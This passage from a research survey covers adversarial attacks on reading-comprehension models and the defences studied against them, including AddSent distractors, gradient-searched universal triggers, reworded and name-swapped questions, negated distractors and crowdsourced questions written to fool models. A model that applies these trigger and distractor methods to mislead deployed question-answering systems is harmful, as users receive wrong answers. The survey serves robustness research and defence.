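Training on AddSentDiverse raised BERT-base's score on AddAny's gibberish attacks by 37 points. It didn't improve QANet's score on AddAny, though it raised QANet's AddSent score by 25 points. How far protection transfers therefore depends on the network as well as on the attacks used in training.

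Liu and colleagues suggest that QANet's simpler design limits what it can learn. Another possible reason is that QANet wasn't first trained on general text, since a network that already has a broad knowledge of language might learn a more general rule from the same examples. The experiment included only one network of this kind, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

The protection also came with larger losses for QANet. AddSentDiverse lowered its clean score from 83.3 to 80.7, and its scores on AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns fell by about 4 points each. Liu and colleagues' method alone raised QANet's AddAny score to 66.9, but combining it with AddSentDiverse, which had worked well for BERT-base, raised the score only to 61.9.

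### Attacks that leave little to recover

Liu and colleagues base much of their claim to general protection on AddAnyExtend, AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns, the three attacks that do not follow the form of the question. Across all four networks, AddSentDiverse raised F1 on these attacks by an average of 1.7 points, and their own method raised it by 4.7. Breaking the averages down by attack gives a less general picture:

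| Attack | Average gain, AddSentDiverse | Average gain, Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| AddAnyExtend | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| AddAnsCtx | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| AddNegAns | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Nearly 80% of their method's total gain comes from AddAnyExtend, the attack most similar to the method's training examples. Neither method helped much against the other two of the three attacks.

There was also less accuracy to recover on those two attacks. Without a defence, ERNIE 2.0 scored 92.5 on clean questions, 86.8 under AddAnsCtx and 89.1 under AddNegAns, so even perfect protection could have added only 5.7 and 3.4 points. When an attack lowers accuracy this little, neither a small gain nor a high score after training is good evidence of whether a defence transfers. BERT-base provides a better test because it lost 14 points under AddAnsCtx and 18.5 under AddNegAns. Liu and colleagues' method recovered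 18% and 38% of those losses, so some protection carried over to grammatical text, but not much.

All five attacks add text, so the results leave open whether either method would protect a model against reworded questions or typing errors.

### Universal triggers

A program can also use gradients to find one piece of text that misleads a model on many passages. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) calls such a text a universal trigger. While AddAny runs a new search for every question, a trigger search runs once for each type of question, such as all questions beginning with "where". The attacker can then add the same words to any passage.

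The attacker first picks the wrong answer that the model should give, such as "new york". The program then looks for the surrounding words $t$ that minimise the average loss for this target answer $\tilde{y}$:

$$\min_t\; \mathbb{E}_{(p,q)}\big[L(\theta;\, t+p,\, q,\, \tilde{y})\big]$$

In this search the loss is low when the model gives the wrong answer, and the parameters $\theta$ stay fixed. The search starts with a word such as "the" repeated in every free position. It adds this text to the front of a batch of passages and computes the average gradient for each trigger word. If a trigger word has the embedding $e_i$, the gradient predicts that replacing it with a word whose embedding is $e'$ will change the loss by about

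$$(e' - e_i)\cdot \nabla_{e_i} L$$

The program can quickly calculate this for the entire vocabulary. It keeps the 20 most promising replacements, tests them on the batch, and carries the five best sequences forward to the next position. It then repeats the process on new batches.

Wallace and colleagues built ten-word triggers against BiDAF using 2,000 questions that they had held out from SQuAD's training data. They tested the triggers on the development set and counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer matched the target exactly. These are the success rates, in percent:

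| Question type | BiDAF, full trigger | BiDAF, target answer alone | QANet, full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6 | 0.6 | 14.2 |
| Who | 48.3 | 13.8 | 21.9 |
| When | 44.0 | 28.6 | 20.8 |
| Where | 46.7 | 16.9 | 9.4 |

The target answer alone was much less effective, so much of the success came from the surrounding words. Many of these words suggest the right type of answer, such as "because" before an answer to a "why" question and "where" around the name of a city. When Wallace and colleagues shortened each question to its first word ("who?", "when?" or "where?"), the triggers worked every time. Apparently, BiDAF often selected the target because it looked like the right type of answer, and the rest of the question had little effect.

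The fake answer in a trigger can be swapped for another. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and kept the other words, the success rate rose to 49.2%. Training a model to reject particular fake answers would therefore offer little protection against a trigger.

The triggers transferred unevenly to other networks. On a version of BiDAF with ELMo word vectors, the "why" trigger succeeded 49.7% of the time, more often than on the model it was built against, but the "who" trigger succeeded only 4.2% of the time. Building triggers against two copies of BiDAF at once usually improved transfer. For "where" questions, this raised the success rate on the ELMo version from 5.9% to 30.7%.

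The success rate of the triggers built against both copies also depended on their position in the passage. Moving them from the front to the end lowered the rate from 39.4% to 13.9% on "when" questions but raised it from 31.6% to 37.4% on "why" questions.

Wallace and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained reading-comprehension model, and left defences to future work. Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, used the triggers to test two models, but had trained both only on ordinary SQuAD questions. One was a standard BERT model. The other split the question and passage into actions and the people or things involved in them, then matched each part of the question to a part of the passage.

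The triggers lowered the standard model's F1 by 8.3 to 16.8 points, depending on the question type, and the matching model's by 2.0 to 5.6. The matching model scored 11.3 points higher than the standard model on AddSent passages containing a distractor, but 3.3 points lower on clean questions. Its design gave it some protection against two different attacks, though it was trained on neither. Chen and Durrett chose this approach partly because they thought adversarial training and similar methods often address only one type of error.

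Neither experiment shows how well a retrained reading-comprehension model would resist triggers. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* reports a result for sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative. The researchers generated triggers that read more like natural phrases, and one attack reduced accuracy to 0.12. Training on the generated triggers raised it to 0.48, still slightly below random guessing.

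For reading comprehension, such an experiment would need more than one trigger. If every attacked training passage contained the same ten words, a model could learn to ignore only those words. A useful test would be to search for new triggers against the retrained model and measure how well they worked.

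## Training on several attacks and on unanswerable questions, from 2020

Nearly all the earlier training attacks added text to a passage. From 2020, researchers also tried mixing several kinds of attack in the training data and training models to notice when a passage does not answer the question. Their results show more clearly which kinds of protection carry over to other attacks.

### Six attacks at once

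Maharana and Bansal trained RoBERTa-base on SQuAD 2.0, so the model could respond that a question had no answer, and then attacked it in six ways. The table shows each attack applied to an invented question from earlier, "Who paid for the repair of Orsby mill?" The passage is "Orsby mill burned down in 1911. Peter Holt met the cost of rebuilding it."

| Attack | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
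| AddSentDiverse | Adds a distractor at a random point | Adds "Anna Reed paid for the repair of Velm mill." |
| AddKSentDiverse | Adds several distractors at random points | Also adds "Anna Reed paid for the repair of Orsby church." |
| AddAnswerPosition | Adds a distractor that contains the correct answer | Adds "Peter Holt paid for the repair of Velm mill." |
| InvalidateAnswer | Removes the sentence with the answer and adds a distractor | Removes the sentence about Peter Holt and adds the one about Anna Reed |
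| PerturbAnswer | Replaces words in the sentence with the answer | "Peter Holt covered the expense of rebuilding it." |
| PerturbQuestion | Rewords the question | "Who met the repair bill for Orsby mill?" |

Under AddAnswerPosition, a model gets credit only for marking "Peter Holt" in the original sentence, because the same words in the distractor are about a different mill. Under InvalidateAnswer, the correct response is that the passage has no answer. Maharana and Bansal reworded the questions using a network from *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018) that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical structure.

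Training on an equal mixture of the six attacks brought large gains on most of them. F1 rose from 43.67 to 60.91 on reworded questions and from 77.75 to 91.41 on passages with the answer removed. However, F1 on unaltered data fell from 81.17 to 78.83.

Maharana and Bansal suspected that equal proportions were not the best ones, so they had a program search for better mixing rates. There are far too many mixtures to try them all. If each of the six attacks could have one of eleven rates, there would be $11^6$, or about 1.8 million, combinations, and testing any one of them means training a model. They tried two ways of searching:

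- In reinforcement learning, a small network proposes mixtures and receives a reward that depends on how well the resulting model does on validation questions.
- In Bayesian optimisation, a statistical model estimates from the results so far which untested mixtures look promising, and the program tries one of those next. This needed less computation.

With the rates found by these searches, adversarial training no longer lowered the clean score. The drop under the equal mixture therefore came at least partly from the mixture's proportions.

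### AddSentDiverse against the other attacks

To test whether protection transfers from one attack to another, Maharana and Bansal also trained a model on AddSentDiverse alone and tested it on attacks that were not in its training data. A model trained on all six attacks can't be used for this test.

With several distractors in the passage, the model's F1 rose from 45.31 to 76.52, 87% of the way from the attacked score to the clean score. This is transfer to a close variant, because each distractor is of the kind the model trained on and only their number is new. Even so, the transfer wasn't guaranteed. Marcus trained a model on single distractors, always at the end of the passage, and it failed when the passage had two.

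The results on the other attacks were much less uniform. In this table, the last column shows the model trained on the equal mixture, which had seen the attack in question along with the five others:

| Test | Ordinary training | AddSentDiverse only | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | 43.67 | 45.23 | 60.91 |
| Reworded answer sentences | 71.97 | 77.28 | 76.42 |
| Removed answers | 77.75 | 70.91 | 91.41 |

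Training on AddSentDiverse raised performance on reworded questions by only 1.6 points, compared with 17.2 for the mixture, so there was almost no transfer. A model can learn to discount a sentence about the wrong mill without practising on unfamiliar wordings of the question. The mixture's gain shows that training on reworded questions helps, although some of the gain may have come from learning patterns in the paraphrasing network's wording. Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable if the network changed a question's meaning.

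On reworded answer sentences, training on AddSentDiverse helped as much as training on the mixture, which included that attack. Its lead of 0.9 points over the mixture is too small to mean much. AddSentDiverse may have helped because both attacks work against models that match words. A distractor is a wrong sentence that shares many words with the question, and rewording leaves the right sentence with fewer shared words, so a model that relies less on shared words should do better on both. The rewording attack had also lowered the score by only about 9 points, which left less to regain.

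When the answer was removed from the passage, training on AddSentDiverse raised the share of questions that the model wrongly tried to answer from 22% to 29%. The likely cause is that AddSentDiverse adds a distractor but always leaves the correct answer in the passage. A model that learns to ignore the distractor and answer anyway will be wrong when the passage contains no answer.

Reworded answer sentences and removed answers are both quite unlike added distractors, yet one score rose and the other fell, so similarity alone doesn't explain these results. For removed answers, the result seems to depend on whether the response that training rewarded is still correct.

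### Training on reworded questions

Reworded questions were the clearest case where training on distractors was not enough. In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) trained models directly on reworded questions and built two test sets from SQuAD 1.1.

The larger test set contains 1,062 questions with small changes in wording. For example, a model correctly answered "flattened" to "What was happening to subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe?" but answered "growth" when the question began "What was going on with". To make these questions, a program looked up an alternative for a word or phrase in a database of paraphrases, and a neural network wrote a new question around it. The program discarded questions whose automatic similarity score showed too great a change in meaning. Two people then checked 3,000 of the remaining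 questions and judged that 78.1% had the same meaning as the original. Gan and Ng used only questions that both people had accepted. Without that check, models would have been marked wrong on some questions whose meaning had changed.

For the other test set, Gan and Ng wrote 56 misleading questions by hand, using words that appear in the passage near a wrong answer of the right type. One passage says that episodes of *Doctor Who* "have been televised since 1963" and that the series was filmed for high-definition television from 2009. BERT-era models could answer 2009 when asked when the programme began "being shown in HDTV", but answered 1963 when asked "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?" Like AddSent, this method exploits word matching, but it changes the question instead of the passage.

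Gan and Ng retrained BERT, BiDAF and DrQA, a reading system from 2017, with 25,000 additional reworded questions that nobody had checked. They did this separately for each test set. For the misleading questions, the program took its alternative phrases from passage sentences that mentioned another person, date or other entity of the same type as the answer. These are the F1 scores:

| Test | Model | Original wording | Reworded, before | Reworded, after | Recovered share |
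|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes | BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 88.62 | 31% |
| Small changes | DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 75.00 | 38% |
| Small changes | BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 75.94 | 73% |
| Misleading | BERT | 89.31 | 63.18 | 73.85 | 41% |
| Misleading | DrQA | 81.02 | 48.94 | 49.86 | 3% |
| Misleading | BiDAF | 81.55 | 38.30 | 47.49 | 21% |

Most of these shares are far below the 80% or more that models recover after training on AddSent distractors, even though the training data here was made for the test. The small changes lowered each model's score by only 2 to 3 points, so the shares for that set are unstable. The misleading questions lowered scores far more, but there are only 56 of them. BERT's exact-match score on them rose from 57.14 to 69.64 after retraining, which is seven more correct answers. BiDAF gained five and DrQA one. Retraining lowered F1 on the full development set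 by at most 1.3 points.

For the misleading set, a program wrote the training questions and people wrote the test questions, so the two were also only roughly alike. A program that inserts phrases from the passage will probably write clumsier questions than a person. Gan and Ng do not report how a model trained for one test set did on the other, so the experiment shows how hard the attacks are to defend against but gives little information about transfer.

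Other researchers used the same test sets to look for broader protection. *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets* (2020) added question-answer pairs to the training data that a program had generated from passages, without imitating any attack. These pairs improved scores on both AddSent and AddOneSent. The paper's own generator, designed for variety, also gave the best results of the methods tested on both of Gan and Ng's sets. Training on paraphrases similar to those in the test, which the researchers knew in advance, helped as well.

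*Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) changed how BERT represents words. This raised F1 by 4.1 points on AddSent and 3.7 on AddOneSent. On Gan and Ng's sets, it raised F1 by 1.0 point on the questions with small changes and 4.2 on the misleading ones. There are 56 misleading questions, so 4.2 points is equivalent to between two and three answers.

How much a model gains from paraphrases may depend on how varied they are. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* tested this on two other tasks, judging sentiment and how two sentences are related. Training on paraphrases with varied grammar made models more robust to such paraphrases on both tasks, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Training on paraphrases made by translating sentences into another language and back also helped with sentence relations, but for sentiment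 it lowered ordinary accuracy and did not significantly improve robustness. The researchers attribute this to the paraphrases' lack of grammatical variety.

Researchers still use this kind of training on language models. *RoParQ* (2025) collects multiple-choice questions that models answer inconsistently when the wording changes, and fine-tunes models to give the same answer to every version. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) gives a model credit for a test question only if it correctly answers every accepted paraphrase. Four language models each wrote up to eight test paraphrases per question, and only one of them had also written the training paraphrases. The gains carried over to paraphrases by the other three and to other datasets. According to the paper, the trained model improved mainly by becoming more consistent on questions it could already answer, not by learning new facts. This is good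 evidence that the gains transfer between sources of paraphrases, but all of these paraphrases belong to the same attack family.

### Questions whose meaning has changed

A model should keep its answer when someone rewords a question but drop it when someone asks a different question. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, attacked models' ability to drop the answer. They call the failure to do so undersensitivity, which is overstability to changes in the question.

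In one of their examples, a passage says that the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT-large answered San Mateo with 98% probability. When the adversarial attack replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, the model gave the same answer with 99% probability.

The attack replaces names in the question with other names of the same type, such as one place with another. If $t$ is the passage, $q$ the original question and $\hat y$ the model's answer to it, the attack succeeds when it finds an altered question $q'$ for which

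$$P(\hat y \mid t, q') > P(\hat y \mid t, q)$$

A changed question counts only if the model keeps the same answer and becomes more confident in it, which makes the test conservative. The program chose replacements from about 5,000 names of each type, taken from Wikipedia paragraphs. At its largest setting, it tried up to 256 randomly chosen names at each step, kept the five most promising questions, and made up to six replacements in a row. This required at most $5 \times 6 \times 256 = 7{,}680$ runs of the model per question.

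The attack succeeded on 54.7% of questions against a BERT-large model trained on SQuAD 2.0, despite the unanswerable questions in its training data. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks and found that 84 of the altered questions were well formed and needed a different answer or none. A second version replaced other words with words of the same part of speech. It succeeded on up to 95% of questions, but only 51 of 100 altered questions were valid, so Welbl and colleagues concentrated on the version that replaced names.

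They tried two defences, both of which added altered questions to the training data with "no answer" as the correct response. In the simpler one, a program made the replacements at random. In the other, it searched for replacements that misled the current model, as in iterative adversarial training. Both used the loss

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(D) + \lambda\, L(D')$$

where $D$ is the ordinary data, $D'$ the altered questions, and $\lambda$ the weight given to them, which was 0.25 on SQuAD 2.0. The attack success rates below are for the largest setting, in percent, and the other columns show F1 on unaltered questions:

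| Training | Attack success | Attack success, new names | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7 | 51.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Random replacements | 18.9 | 20.7 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Searched replacements | 28.3 | 23.8 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Both defences worked almost as well or better when the attack used names not available during training, so the models had not just memorised which names were wrong. The attack with new names is still a variant of the trained one, comparable to giving AddSent a new list of fake answers.

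Training on random replacements lowered the attack's success rate more than training on replacements found by search, although the search was supposed to find more harmful examples. Welbl and colleagues think the model may have overfitted the examples found by search. To reduce the computation needed for training, they limited the search to one replacement and 32 candidate names, so it covered only a small part of what the full attack could try.

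Training on random replacements may protect the model partly by making it predict "no answer" more often. F1 fell by 4.9 points on answerable questions and rose by 4.7 on unanswerable ones, leaving the average unchanged. A model that predicts "no answer" more often will resist this attack better, even if it reads the question no more carefully. This can't explain all of the improvement, because training on searched replacements lowered F1 on answerable questions by only 0.7 points and still reduced the attack's success rate by about half.

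### From altered questions to distractors

Welbl and colleagues also tested the model trained on random replacements against Jia and Liang's attacks. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 66.0 to 70.3 and on AddOneSent from 74.9 to 76.5, while its clean score on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 81.4 to 82.1. They did not report this test for searched replacements.

The training changed only questions, while the AddSent test changed only passages. Because no passage in the added training data contained a distractor, the model could not have learned where distractors go or which fake answers they contain. The gain on AddSent was also much larger than the gain on clean questions, so general improvement does not account for it.

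AddSent alters the question, then adds a statement to the passage that answers the altered version. Welbl and colleagues also alter the question, but they ask the model the altered version and leave the passage as it was. Both attacks require the model to notice that the question and a sentence in the passage are about different things, despite their similar wording. Training on one therefore gives practice in a comparison that the other requires.

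The transfer was still modest. On AddOneSent, exact match rose by 0.1, from 70.1 to 70.2, and the 1.6-point gain in F1 could partly be chance. Calculating the share of the lost score that training recovered would be misleading, because the clean score is for SQuAD 2.0, while both attacks use questions from version 1.1. But training on AddSentDiverse helps far more against AddSent. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, it raised BERT-large's score on that attack by 26 points.

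Another test suggests that the training on altered questions did make models rely less on a shortcut. Welbl and colleagues trained BERT-base on SQuAD questions whose passages contained only one candidate of the right type, such as a single date for a "when" question. The model could answer these without reading the rest of the question. They then tested it on passages with several candidates:

| Answer type | Trained with the shortcut | With altered questions added | Trained without the shortcut |
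|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

A model can learn to pick the only date in a passage without using the whole question. Training on altered questions discourages this shortcut, because the date is the wrong answer when the question is about something else. Adding these questions closed between 23% and 34% of the gap to a model whose training data had no such shortcut.

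### The hidden robustness of SQuAD 2.0 models

If altered questions help against distractors, the unanswerable questions that people wrote for SQuAD 2.0 might too. These closely resemble answerable questions and often differ in only one detail. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT (a variant of BERT that learned to predict whole phrases) on one of the two versions of SQuAD. They then tested the models on answerable questions with distractors from an automatic version of AddOneSent.

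At first, the extra training seemed to have made the models worse. RoBERTa scored 70.5 F1 under attack after training on version 1.1 and 58.0 after training on version 2.0. The version 2.0 models scored lower because they often responded that the question had no answer. That response is always wrong on these tests and scores zero, the same as choosing the distractor.

Tran and colleagues then removed the option to refuse, so that each model had to give its most probable answer from the passage. Suppose a model assigns 0.45 to "no answer", 0.35 to the correct answer and 0.20 to the distractor. It normally refuses, but if it has to answer, it gets the question right. These are the F1 scores, with the share of the version 1.1 model's loss that version 2.0 training regained once the model had to answer:

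| Model | Version 1.1, clean | Version 1.1, attacked | Version 2.0, attacked | Version 2.0, attacked, must answer | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 | 24% |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 | 22% |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 31% |

On clean questions, the version 2.0 models that had to answer scored within 0.2 points of the version 1.1 models. Tran and colleagues call the advantage under attack "hidden robustness" because it does not show in the scores on clean questions. The training data again contained no added distractors, so this is a second case, tested on three networks, in which training on unanswerable questions helped against AddSent-style attacks.

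Removing the option to refuse works only when someone knows that every question has an answer. In practice, some questions have none, and the system would invent answers to them. A refusal is also often less harmful than a wrong answer, but F1 does not distinguish between them. For the RoBERTa model trained on version 1.1, the attack changed the answers to 24.5% of all questions from right to wrong. For the version 2.0 model, it changed 8.0% from right to wrong and another 20.5% from right to a refusal. A user who minded wrong answers more than missing ones might prefer the second model despite its lower score.

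Tran and colleagues also looked at the questions where the attack had turned a right answer into a refusal. These questions were hard for both models. The version 2.0 RoBERTa model's second choice was often correct, scoring 44.7 F1, but the version 1.1 model scored higher, at 50.3. The version 2.0 model's advantage must therefore have come from the remaining questions, where it averaged about 83 against the version 1.1 model's 76, by calculation from the published scores.

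The version 2.0 models also did better under attack on other datasets. Tran and colleagues tested the same models, without retraining them, on five collections of questions about web pages, news articles and Wikipedia. The version 2.0 models again had to answer. Averaged over the three networks and five datasets, they scored 53.7 on clean questions, slightly below the 54.5 of the version 1.1 models. Under attack, they scored 42.3 and the version 1.1 models scored 39.3. The exception was HotpotQA, where SpanBERT pulled the average for the version 2.0 models below that of the version 1.1 models. BERT and RoBERTa still did better there under attack after training on version 2.0.

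### An attack that uses what these models learned

The version 2.0 models refused to answer so often under attack that Tran and colleagues suspected these models had learned a shortcut of their own. They thought a model finds the sentence with the most words in common with the question and decides from that sentence alone whether the question has an answer, refusing if the sentence doesn't fit.

To test this, they designed a distractor that closely repeats the question but clearly contradicts it. A program puts "not" before the first adjective in the question, adds a fake answer and turns the result into a statement. For example, when the question is which choice is typically left independent to keep a discussion abstract, the correct answer is "encoding" and the distractor ends with "base64 choice is typically left not independent". A careful reader can dismiss the distractor immediately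 and look elsewhere in the passage.

The models were free to refuse in this test. These are the results:

| Model | Clean F1 | Attacked F1 | Right answers that became refusals | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.8 | 24.2 | 45.4% | 17.7% |
| RoBERTa | 78.1 | 21.0 | 41.8% | 17.5% |
| SpanBERT | 87.3 | 28.6 | 37.9% | 22.8% |

The last two columns are percentages of all the questions in the test. F1 fell by 57 to 61 points, more than twice the drop under AddOneSent, and most of the lost answers became refusals, as expected if the models use the suspected shortcut. Poor grammar is unlikely to be the cause. Tran and colleagues rated 100 distractors from each attack and found 8 meaningless ones among the negated sentences and 31 among those from their automatic AddOneSent. More of the negated sentences were awkward, however, because people usually write "insignificant"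 rather than "not significant".

The experiment lacks two comparisons that would make the result easier to interpret. Tran and colleagues did not report how models trained on version 1.1 handle negated distractors, so it isn't certain that training on unanswerable questions created the weakness. They also did not force the version 2.0 models to answer. If the correct answer was usually the second choice here too, forcing an answer would recover much of the lost accuracy, as before.

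A similar problem can go unnoticed with unanswerable questions. Adding distractors to these questions lowered BERT's score by only 2.9 points, from 72.2 to 69.3. But with the distractors, BERT answered 10.4% of the questions after correctly refusing them before, and refused another 7.4% that it had wrongly answered. These new refusals raised the score, although the questions were no clearer. BERT may have refused them only because the distractor fit the question badly.

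## Training on questions written by people to fool a model, from 2020

Tran and colleagues designed their negated distractor by guessing which shortcut the models had learned. In adversarial data collection, hundreds of people make similar guesses and immediately see whether they were right. Each person writes questions about a passage until the model gets one wrong, and the questions that fool the model become training data.

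### How the collection works

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, paid crowdworkers to write such questions about passages from SQuAD:

1. The worker writes a question and highlights the correct answer in the passage.
2. The model answers at once, and a program calculates the F1 between the two answers. If it is above 40%, the model wins and the worker tries again.
3. Otherwise the worker wins, and the question goes into the dataset.
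4. Three other people answer each validation and test question. If none of them gives the worker's answer, the researchers discard the question.

The 40% threshold allows for small differences in highlighting. If the worker marks "New York" and the model answers "New York City", the F1 score is 80%, so the model wins.

AddSent builds every distractor from the same template, but people can look for a different weakness each time. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) includes one question that fooled BERT. The passage says that a new Indian stock exchange, the INX, will have a named head "with other staff from the BSE", the Bombay Stock Exchange. A crowdworker asked, "Where will the workers of the INX come from?" The passage is unaltered and these questions have no clean version, so the recovered share can't be calculated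 for them.

Bartolo and colleagues examined 100 questions from each dataset. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57 of the SQuAD questions and 8 of those written to fool BiDAF. The new questions more often required recognising a paraphrase, using outside knowledge or combining several statements. Some of this difference may be due to the instructions, which told workers to avoid words from the passage.

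### Questions against weaker and stronger models

The workers wrote questions to fool BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which had all been trained on SQuAD and scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 F1 on it. They fooled BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. For each model, the researchers collected 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions.

For 12% to 17% of the questions checked, none of the three other people gave the same answer as the worker. The researchers removed these questions from the validation and test sets. They did not check every training question this way, so the training data probably contains some wrong or debatable answers.

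Some questions were hard only for the copy of the model that the workers had faced. The original BERT scored 5.3 F1 on the test questions written against it, while copies trained on the same data from different random starting points averaged 29.4. For RoBERTa, the scores were 5.9 and 26.7. A defence should therefore be compared with a freshly trained copy, not with the one the workers had beaten.

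To see whether training on questions against one model helps with questions against another, Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions of each kind. The SQuAD questions came from the same passages as the adversarial ones. These are the F1 scores:

| Training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
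| Against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training on questions written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model than RoBERTa, raised the score on questions written to fool RoBERTa by 17.8 points. That is about 94% of the 18.9-point gain from training on questions written to fool RoBERTa. Less of the benefit carried over in the other direction. On questions written to fool BiDAF, training on RoBERTa questions raised the score by 3.3 points, compared with 10.5 for training on BiDAF questions.

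Training on questions written to fool stronger models lowered the SQuAD score more. The score fell by 2.8 points with questions written against BiDAF and by 10.7 with questions written against RoBERTa. This loss disappeared when the researchers added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set instead of using them alone. In that setup, the questions written against RoBERTa gave the best results on all three adversarial tests. When trained on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored 52.7 on the questions written against RoBERTa, up from 26.7 with SQuAD alone. People scored 73.7 on the same questions.

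BiDAF learned very little from any of the adversarial sets. Adding questions written to fool BiDAF to the SQuAD training data raised its score on new questions of that kind only from 21.3 to 24.4. BiDAF and QANet, which were not first trained on general text, both gained less from adversarial training than the networks that were.

The researchers also tested the models on Natural Questions and on DROP, a dataset whose questions often require comparisons or arithmetic. After training on questions written to fool BiDAF, RoBERTa's F1 rose from 39.4 to 55.4 on DROP and from 62.8 to 66.9 on Natural Questions. DROP's creators had also used BiDAF to reject questions that were too easy, so the larger gain was on another adversarially collected dataset. After training on questions written to fool RoBERTa, its F1 on Natural Questions was 61.6, slightly lower than after training on SQuAD.

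Different workers wrote the SQuAD questions years earlier, following different instructions, so these comparisons can't show how much of the difference between the datasets comes from asking people to fool a model.

### A controlled comparison

Kaushik and colleagues removed this uncertainty by assigning workers to groups at random. One group tried to fool BERT-large, another tried to fool ELECTRA-large, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage for the same base pay. Workers trying to fool a model earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions from 741 writers.

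The researchers also matched the number of questions from each passage. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, they put those two in a "fooled" dataset. They picked two of the same five at random for an "all attempts" dataset, and two at random from the questions written about that passage without a model for an "ordinary" dataset. Each of the three BERT datasets had about 11,300 training questions.

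They trained three networks on each dataset and tested them on the adversarial questions from *Beat the AI* and on twelve other datasets from a 2019 competition, MRQA. These are averages of the published exact-match scores for the BERT datasets:

| Network | Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fooled | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| BERT | All attempts | 19.5 | 30.2 |
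| BERT | Ordinary | 17.7 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | Fooled | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| RoBERTa | All attempts | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | Fooled | 20.6 | 29.5 |
| ELECTRA | All attempts | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| ELECTRA | Ordinary | 20.6 | 35.9 |

On the adversarial tests, RoBERTa averaged 8.5 points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary questions. BERT and ELECTRA showed no such improvement. On the twelve other datasets, training on ordinary questions gave every network its best average. One of the few exceptions among the individual datasets was DROP, which was also collected adversarially. RoBERTa scored 34.1 on it after training on the questions that had fooled BERT and 24.4 after training on ordinary ones. This again suggests that the gains are mostly on adversarially collected data.

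Mixing the new questions with existing data did not remove the disadvantage. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the twelve datasets after training on 23,100 questions from a version of Natural Questions. Adding ordinary questions raised the average to 47.7, and adding all the questions written to fool a model raised it to 47.0, but adding only those that succeeded lowered it to 42.2. Bartolo and colleagues had found no such loss on SQuAD when they combined their questions with SQuAD's own training data, but the SQuAD test questions closely matched most of the combined training data.

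These twelve datasets are not attacks, so a lower score on them means that a model does worse on other questions, not that a new kind of attack has fooled it.

The questions that had fooled BERT were usually less useful than a random selection of all attempts. For RoBERTa, the random selection gave nearly all the benefit of ordinary questions on the other datasets and the largest gain on the adversarial tests. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool the model may matter more than succeeding. Errors may also partly explain this, because a question counts as fooling the model whenever the model disagrees with the worker, even if the worker is wrong or the question is unclear. Keeping only these questions is therefore likely to concentrate the mistakes. One of them was "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which asks for two things at once. Other workers checked only about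 20% of the questions.

The human questions also followed patterns. Of 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT, 587 began with "what" and 50 with "when", compared with 416 and 148 in the matching set of ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues think that BERT was good at finding dates, and that workers who wanted the bonus noticed this and stopped asking for them. In samples of 100 questions, workers facing BERT also seemed to ask for numerical reasoning more often. These habits are much looser than AddSent's template, but they still make the training data more like other adversarially collected data than like ordinary questions.

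### Generating more questions in the same style

Human questions are expensive, so a follow-up to *Beat the AI*, *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), used the 30,000 adversarial training questions to teach a program to write more. The program works in four stages:

1. **Passage.** It takes a passage from SQuAD's training data.
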